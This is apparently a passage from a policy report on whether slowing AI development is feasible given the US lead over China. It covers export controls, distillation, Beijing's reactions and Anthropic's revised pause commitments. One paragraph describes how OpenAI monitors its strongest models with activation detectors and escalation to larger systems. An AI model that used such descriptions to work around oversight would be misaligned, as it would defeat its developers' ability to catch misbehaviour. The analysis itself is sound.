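The speed limit is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Each wait would delay a company's research by less than the full 60 to 90 days, because staff could keep using the previous model. If a new model let researchers work 30% faster, they could do 75 days' work in about 58, so a 75-day wait would set them back about 17 days. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would set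 it back about three. If the new model doubled their speed, the 75-day wait would set them back more than five weeks. The rule would therefore have little effect on a company whose staff still do most of the research, and a large effect on one where AI does most of it, which is the case that worries Amodei.

The fifth principle comes closest to a general slowdown and leaves the most to later decisions. The law would block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The length of the delay would depend on where officials set the thresholds and what they accepted as an improvement. The "extra year or two" mentioned in September would be a generous estimate.

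Amodei wanted all this alongside strong export controls, an end to Chinese use of rented data centres, better protection of model weights and action against distillation. He endorsed three bills on chips and opposed using a federal law to override stricter state laws. In May, Anthropic's paper on 2028 recommended restrictions on China without any new safety duty for American companies. Six months later Amodei, its chief executive, asked for both, which the buying-time argument requires.

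Congress may not pass either half in the form he wants. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation that passed.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on its next frontier model in November. It moved the start to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said it would wait longer if he was dissatisfied with progress by then. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. Under the second premise of the Chinese argument, a leader should use its time and resources in these ways.

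Six weeks is a modest delay, between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei described and at most about a ninth of the extra year or two he had asked for. He called it "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The gap between American companies is the relevant one for Anthropic, because it would lose ground to OpenAI and Google long before it lost any to a Chinese developer.

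There are also reasons to doubt how much the argument for pacing contributed to the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October prospectus, and at the time explained it as protection against theft. One critic accused the company of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as restraint. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was a deliberate attempt to meet a higher standard. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day the essay appeared, eleven days after the company went public.

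The evaluators could in principle settle such disputes, but their access is narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment, which OpenAI matched, but complained that the companies were withholding part of what they had promised to protect trade secrets. When METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, reported in November on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so a sceptic in Beijing would still have to take much of the report on trust.

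### The replies from Beijing

Chinese officials and state media responded to the September essay within days, and nearly all treated it as an attack. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial described in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The state-owned China Daily accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their proposed cooperation to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

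The hostility is easy to understand, because Amodei had written that he wanted to slow China's progress. The commentators also suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had earlier criticised Washington's turn to strategic competition, told the Global Times that Amodei was protecting his company from cheap Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. He added that people should take the long-term risks seriously, a concession missing from most of the coverage.

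Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, came closest to arguing that the United States uses the time it gains to race. "No company will actually slow down," he told the Global Times. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Qi (2026) reports his comments in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, alongside those of two trade researchers, who said the whole American debate was an effort to preserve hegemony.

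Ma's two sentences state the third premise as a prediction about companies. Each developer gains if its rivals slow down and loses if it slows down alone, so even executives who sincerely want the industry to slow down may keep going. Amodei largely agrees. He wrote in November that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could put the public at risk. He concluded that the law should bind every company, while Ma concluded that the talk of slowing down was a way to put pressure on China.

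Taken literally, the prediction failed in less than three months, when Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. Ma could fairly reply that this is a small exception, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. His claim would be weaker if the delay grew or a second company also delayed a run. The September essay also proposed using embedded evaluators to check whether companies were keeping their word, and Ma did not say why this check would fail.

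Xiang Ligang, another telecoms commentator, called Amodei's position contradictory. Amodei says that pacing AI development worldwide will require China's cooperation, but he also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models to widen the American lead.

Seeking an agreement while keeping the controls is logically consistent. Governments have often put pressure on a rival while negotiating with it, and Anthropic argued in May that a large lead would give Washington leverage. But in November Amodei described his third step as international coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so he was not offering to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement. China would have to slow its developers while they were behind and accept that they would stay behind. In return it would get a slower United States and a smaller chance of an accident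 that could harm everyone. That might be a good bargain for a government that thought a catastrophe was likely, but one that thought the warnings were exaggerated would see it as a request to make the American lead permanent. Plan A avoids this problem because it would bind both countries to the same ceiling.

The Global Times editorial also said that excluding China from global work on AI would increase the costs of trial and error and the risk of losing control. Chinese developers who do not know how an American system failed may well repeat the failure. The third step of Amodei's plan would allow some exchange of safety information, but his measures on distillation and model security would tend to limit it, and he did not say which safety findings he would share.

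Some Western readers were also unpersuaded. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. A lead protects the United States against China only if the most advanced systems obey their owners, so Amodei's reason for wanting a large lead is weakest if his warnings about control prove right. Amodei proposes pacing to address the control problem, which means accepting a smaller lead than the United States could have.

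Xin Qiang of Fudan University criticized Washington, telling Chen that fear of China's progress was shaping American policy, so that containing China took up more attention while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". This is a careful version of the third premise, and the article gives good evidence for it. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he had recently said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. If a lead made governments cautious, one would expect the president to have said so in that answer.

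The replies mostly addressed motive, though. China Daily's joke about the club is a real objection to the second step, which would let companies in democracies write standards without Chinese companies. The Global Times commentators said almost nothing about the first step. They did not ask who would choose the evaluators, what the evaluators could publish or whether a company could dismiss them. Those questions would have helped the Chinese argument more than another account of Anthropic's commercial interests, because a promise to slow down that outsiders cannot check is worth very little to China.

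### China's own record on safety

On September 14, the day Guo complained of fearmongering, China published an updated AI safety governance framework. An official cybersecurity standards body wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times' report on the slowdown call, the framework warns that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which is the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. It also says the possibility of AI developing faster than people can anticipate or control "demands attention and vigilance".

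Chinese regulators had reached a similar view in a document meant for their own industry, which makes it hard to maintain that Amodei invented the danger to contain China. But attention and vigilance are much weaker measures than a waiting period or a limit on training, and a framework can name a risk without obliging developers to act on it. Graham Webster observed in 2025 that China had detailed rules for products on the market but few for the dangers of future frontier models, and that is still a reasonable description of the difference. Ma Jihua told Chen that China was developing the technology and its governance in parallel, but he did not mention any model that a Chinese company had delayed as a result.

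Evidence about the Chinese developers themselves is thin, and much of it comes from their American competitors and the US government. The figures Anthropic cited in May on safety testing and malicious requests suggest weaker safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and gave this as a reason for American companies to keep their lead. None of this shows what companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek do privately before training a model, and a developer may test carefully without publishing the results.

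Their releases are easier to observe. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese developers published the weights of new flagship models in nearly every month of 2026. Anyone can download, run and study such a model, which helps independent safety researchers and lets them check the companies' claims in ways they can't with closed American models. But the developer cannot withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous fault, and users can remove its safeguards. On one index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, was less than a point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Publishing weights becomes harder to defend on safety grounds as open models approach the abilities that led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict their own models.

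If China is also racing, that affects what critics in Beijing can ask for, though it does not make the buying-time argument sound. In August Yuyuan Tantian demanded that the United States accept outside audits of its AI companies before asking China to restrict dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside evaluators, though the arrangements are imperfect. The same demand now applies to Chinese developers, whom Amodei's proposed law could not cover.

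### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

The two governments began to talk while commentators traded accusations. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. They reached no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but American officials had already announced plans for a line to report incidents. Each government then published its own account of the outcome, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

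The channel is meant for emergencies like the one in July. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. How well the channel would work depends on whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end. Stephen Wu, an investor, raised both questions in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a November AFP report in The Straits Times. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would require different officials.

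*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Such exchanges could address part of the Global Times' complaint about trial and error. But they could take place without either country slowing down, and neither government has proposed using the dialogue to discuss the pace of AI development.

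Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips. Xi called for more coordination on safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. The most definite result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But at the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China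 Safety Coordination* (2026).

These meetings are some evidence against the practical form of Xiang's objection. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the new chip rule, yet Xi discussed AI safety with Trump that same week. The two countries can evidently cooperate on a telephone line and a statement about weapons despite the restrictions. An agreement to pace AI development would require far more of both, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that any kind of arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

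Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. But in May, Trump had cited the same lead as a reason to postpone a voluntary safety review at home. The two decisions are consistent if he will accept only safety measures that don't reduce the lead, and his agreements with Xi have not reduced it so far. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have a tariff truce to settle.

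## How much time the chip controls have gained

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models were three to ten months behind the best American ones. The part of that gap caused by the controls is harder to establish, because nobody can observe a Chinese AI industry free to buy all the chips it wanted.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score and measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score. Since 2023 they have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

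The lag varies so much because scores jump when developers release new models. In July 2025 an Alibaba model scored 145, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored four months earlier. DeepSeek's December flagship scored just under 145, and by then Google's model was more than eight months old and the best American score had risen to 154. The scores are also imprecise. According to Epoch AI, the plausible range for the Alibaba model is 142 to 148, and the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the six-point range represents about five months of progress, which is nearly as long as the average lag.

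Epoch dates models by public release, which hides part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners in April 2026. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies rush to release theirs. Its analyst would add two months to Epoch's figure for the lead.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cyber tasks only. It found that leading Chinese models with published weights matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, about six months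 behind in cyber capability. These results are more useful for judging when attackers will have a dangerous tool than for judging when a Chinese model could take over AI research.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suggests that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. If he is right, the shortest estimates understate how far behind Chinese models are.

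### A gap in scores and a gap in months

Chinese media often cite a number that looks much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Chinese business outlet Caixin reported this as near parity, and Yuyuan Tantian cited the figure against Anthropic.

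The 2.7% comes from Arena, where the gap was 17% in 2023, as War on the Rocks notes. Arena asks users which of two answers they prefer and scores the models on a scale like the one for chess players. If the best model has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that users prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Models that differ this little in everyday conversation could still differ greatly in difficult work, such as finding a flaw in an operating system.

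A percentage gap also can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores are rising. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 across a set of tests, but a Western model as good as GLM-5.2 had come out only four months earlier. The American lead therefore looks wider as a percentage than it does in months. On a test where progress has almost stopped, a 2.7% gap could represent a year of work.

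Advocates of buying time need to know the gap in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measures it in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model has just matched. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. For Kimi K3, the backward-looking gap was about a month and a half on one popular index and about five months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its release.

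The forward-looking gap is the better guide to a slowdown because it is the time China would need to catch up if the United States stopped advancing. Most published estimates instead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so they come out shorter when the leader has recently sped up. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights, most of which are Chinese, have been four months and eight points behind since January 2026. At 14 points a year, closing eight points would take about seven months. This forecast will be wrong if Chinese progress speeds up or stalls.

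### What compute explains and what copying gives back

The most useful estimate of where the American lead comes from is a model by the Institute for Progress. According to ChinaTalk, the model starts from the finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months, which leaves it close to the lead that Epoch measures.

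A sixteen-to-one American advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. Before distillation, an advantage of *R* to one gives a lead of roughly 3.25 × log₂ *R* months. Distillation cancels two doublings, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Copying saves so much because American companies now train their models largely by trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that they use more than half of their compute to have models attempt tasks repeatedly and learn from their successes, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip most of the failed attempts and train on the answers that worked. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's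 score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Six and a half months is still the weakest number in the calculation. The institute derived it partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, because no Chinese company discloses how much it copies from American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimated that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

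ChinaTalk suspects the true benefit of following is larger, because a company a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, avoid methods that have already failed and pick up ideas from departing employees. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology, where a small academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. Ending distillation would not remove these other advantages.

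The institute's scale can also be used to check the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic said was possible by 2028. The company put the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months" and said the longer lead depended on tighter chip controls and much less distillation. With no distillation, today's 16-fold compute advantage would give a lead of 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute, which would give only 11 months on this scale.

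Stricter enforcement could gain more time than that study suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of them, the American compute advantage would triple to about 48 to one and the lead without distillation would be about 18 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in August 2026 that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools could push the advantage well above 100 to one, and that the lead might exceed two years in the best case. Anthropic also expects a compute advantage to compound once AI systems do most of the research. The upper half of the range depends on this prediction, which could be right but concerns a stage of development that has barely begun.

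American companies began to defend themselves against distillation more seriously in the autumn. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that Chinese firms now collect 90–99% less data because of its new measures, which might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. It expects the copiers to find ways round the measures. According to ChinaTalk, resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but when the model writes software, they still have to show users the code and the actions it takes. As CNAS (2026) points out, Chinese developers also keep what they have already learned from each generation of American models.

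In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the gap could grow from between three and six months to about nine. It cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it could no longer rent enough advanced chips. This is some of the best evidence so far that restricting compute delays Chinese models. But the new defences against distillation came at almost the same time as the restrictions on rented chips, so if the gap does reach nine months in 2027, it will be hard to tell which caused it.

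### Controls, money and talent

In its August report, IFP credited the export controls with a roughly tenfold American advantage in compute and a resulting lead of about eight months. This attributes the whole compute gap to the controls, but American companies would have more chips anyway because they have more money. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, which leaves out much state funding. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

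AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* separates the effect of the controls from the effect of lower Chinese spending. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as their American rivals. By that estimate, the same Chinese spending would have bought 1.6 times as much compute without the controls. On the Institute for Progress's scale, that difference is worth only about two months.

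This estimate is probably too low. Prices can't fully reflect a shortage in which companies are unable to buy enough good chips, and Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been sure of delivery. A higher estimate is that the difference in spending accounts for a factor of four in the 16-fold gap and the controls account for the other factor of four, which would make the controls worth six and a half months. If distillation recovers half of the lead that compute creates, the controls have added between one and a little over three months to the lead that Epoch observes. Without them, a seven-month lead would have been about four to six months.

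This range is rough because the figures come from different years and count different companies. It could be too low, since Chinese companies with few chips can serve few customers, and so the controls have probably caused part of the shortage of money as well. But Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that China would have gone without some American chips even under looser rules, which would make the range too high.

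Talent explains less of the lead than money does. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number of them stay there to work. Chinese developers have also produced original methods for getting more from each chip. ChinaTalk doubts that these methods can make up for the shortage of compute, since researchers with more chips can test more ideas and soon learn of their rivals' best discoveries. Anthropic also argues that better methods depend partly on compute. If so, the controls slow Chinese research on efficiency too, and an estimate that counts only chips misses some of the controls' effect.

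### Whether the controls help China do without American chips

Critics argue that the controls gain the United States months now but will shrink its lead later. A Chinese developer that can't rely on Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, whose profits then pay for better chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) observes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a self-sufficient chip industry. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If this effort succeeds, Washington will no longer be able to slow China by withholding chips, and it will have given up the influence it gets from selling them.

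Anthropic replies that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls and have not made China self-sufficient. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't buy the machines that make the most advanced chips, and it is short of the fast memory AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, and the rest used stockpiled memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

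The figures for Huawei are strong evidence about the next two years but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a company's share can fall while its output and skill increase. The controls probably increase demand for Chinese chips. But Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it would protect its chipmakers even if the United States sold chips freely, so relaxing the controls might not slow those chipmakers much. Whether it is worth gaining time now if China has a better chip industry later depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If that happens by 2028, several extra months are well worth a better Chinese chip industry in 2035. If it takes until the late 2030s, the United States may have used its advantage too early.

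### Six months of safety work out of two different leads

In 2025 Amodei suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. The simplest way to do this would be to stop American progress completely for six months, although a year at half speed would use up the same amount of the lead. If Chinese developers keep their pace, either option would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, and the seven-month lead that Epoch estimates to one. One month is less than the error in any of the estimates above, so Washington could not be sure that it was still ahead.

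The assumption that Chinese developers would keep their pace conflicts with ChinaTalk's point that followers slow down when the leader does. Its December 2026 analysis estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. According to a paraphrase in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let them overtake it.

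ChinaTalk's estimates suggest a simple calculation. Suppose learning from American models always halves the gap that Chinese developers' own efforts would leave. If the American lead is seven months, it would be 14 months without that learning. If American developers then stopped for six months, the gap without learning would fall to eight months, and the actual lead would fall to four.

| Lead before the stop | Chinese developers | Lead after six months | Assumption that drives the result |
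|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Keep their pace | 18 months | The United States has a two-year lead to begin with |
| 7 months | Keep their pace | 1 month | Chinese progress does not depend on new American models |
| 7 months | Slow down too | 4 months | Learning from American models always closes half of the gap |
| 24 months | Slow down too | 21 months | A two-year lead is possible while China still learns this much |

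The last result is unrealistic. If learning closed half of the gap, a two-year lead would require an underlying gap of four years and, on the Institute for Progress's scale, an American compute advantage of tens of thousands to one. A two-year lead is plausible only if Chinese developers can no longer learn much from American models, and in that case they would not slow down when the Americans did. So Amodei's original figure of 18 months is the right one for a two-year lead.

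The same trade-off applies to shorter leads. If the United States could prevent China from learning anything from its models, the lead would grow from seven months to 14, and a six-month stop would reduce it to eight, which is still better than the four months in the table. But Chinese developers would keep their pace through the American stop, so each month of it would shorten the lead by a full month.

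Four months is probably too optimistic. Chinese developers would still have several months of existing American advances to absorb when the stop began, so they might hardly slow down at first. If they kept the full seven months' benefit throughout, the lead would fall to one month, as in the simple case. They would also depend less on American models if their own began to do useful AI research. Even so, ChinaTalk's broader conclusion that the United States could slow down without losing its lead is reasonable.

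Slowing down by moving compute would also reduce the lead less than stopping work would. Each step up in capability requires several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up half of its chips loses much less than half of its lead. If American developers moved half of the compute they use to improve capabilities into safety research, their 16-fold advantage would become eightfold. The underlying lead would shrink by about three and a quarter months, and the actual lead by less than two months. ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to hold finished models for longer before release. This would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would get each model later, but it would not count as pacing.

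The chip controls matter most if Chinese developers would not slow down. By the rough estimate above, the American lead would be four to six months without the controls, so a six-month American stop would leave China level or up to two months ahead. With the controls, the United States would still lead by a month after the stop. If Chinese developers would slow down as much as the table assumes, the United States could stop for six months without the controls and still be one to three months ahead. Few governments would feel safe with so small a lead, but on those figures the United States would not need the controls to slow down for six months.

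## What American AI companies have done with their lead

By most estimates, American developers could have slowed down for several months in 2026 and stayed ahead of China. They showed no sign of doing so until the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training to work on safety. This complicates the Chinese claim that American companies use their lead only to race.

### Progress and safety effort

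AI companies advertise their new models but rarely publish what share of their staff or compute goes to safety, so the speed of their progress is much easier to measure than their safety effort. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 161.3 in April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the recent trend of 14.

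Releases also came closer together. Anthropic took 111 days to get from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, then 73, 70 and 42 days for the next three versions. Fable 5 followed 12 days later. A company can split one advance into several releases, so shorter intervals do not prove faster progress, but the scores show no sign of a slowdown.

There is no total for safety spending to compare with private investment in American AI, and the existing safety figures measure very different things.

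In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and pledged to give it, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Because the pledge was based on OpenAI's compute in 2023, it would amount to only 2% of the company's total after four years if that total grew tenfold.

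OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Since August, OpenAI has used AI systems to watch its strongest models whenever they use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass suspicious cases to larger systems, which examine what the model did and why. If one of these systems reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

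With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for the monitored work. On the Institute for Progress's scale, losing a sixth of all American compute would shorten the lead by less than a month, and OpenAI monitors only part of its work this way. The monitoring is still a much larger burden than the 2% that Scott Alexander expected from safety laws and outside audits, and OpenAI took it on without a law requiring it. But monitoring is a form of containment, which helps OpenAI catch a model that misbehaves without improving anyone's understanding of how to train one that won't.

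Research papers are a poor guide to what companies do. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, but it included papers by authors everywhere, most of them in universities. Companies also have good commercial reasons to publish safety findings and keep their best training methods secret, so a count of their papers would probably overstate how much of their research concerns safety.

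In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, published outside experts' grades of seven developers' practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus, while the two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. None of the seven scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades depend partly on how much a company discloses, and they predate the events of 2026 described below.

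### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that has not yet slowed down may still have committed to doing so when the danger is greater. Anthropic had the best-known commitment of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

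Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the company's earlier policy on February 24, 2026. The company now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

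An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, and did not single out China in either explanation.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. First, if all its serious competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Second, it will wait if it is well ahead, meaning that it has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe, but only "until and unless we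 no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic's promise applies the buying-time argument to one company. Anthropic says it would use a significant lead to work on safety if it had one, and would stop when the lead ran out. It does not say how many months would count as significant. The promise also does not distinguish between Chinese and American competitors, so a law that kept every Chinese developer three years behind would not trigger it if OpenAI were about to build a similar model.

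The promise also takes effect late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways for a model to count as highly capable. The first is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, for reasons plausibly connected with automation. In the company's example, a developer's effective training resources, counting both chips and better methods, normally grow ninefold in a year. Doubling that speed means two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold.

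In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This makes some sense, because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it means AI could be doing much of Anthropic's research before this promise to delay applied.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and had added regular public reports on risk. Their first reaction was still "rather negative". An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned from the start that it might do so if other developers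 made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably.

On another forum, LessWrong, a reader of the same post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold it to account. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

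Both accounts of the old promise weaken the case for buying time. If the promise was binding, Anthropic broke it before a rival forced it to choose. If the company could always withdraw it, nobody should have counted on it when deciding whether chip controls would make AI safer. The withdrawal is good evidence for the third premise of the Chinese argument, although it concerns what Anthropic was willing to promise rather than what it did. Its conduct later in the year was somewhat better. In April it had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy did not cover, and in November it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks while OpenAI and Google were close behind or ahead of it.

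### Rivals at home

Anthropic's reasoning depends on how close the nearest competitor is, and that competitor is usually American. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for nearly a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Half of the 17 models that took the lead held it for about seven weeks or less.

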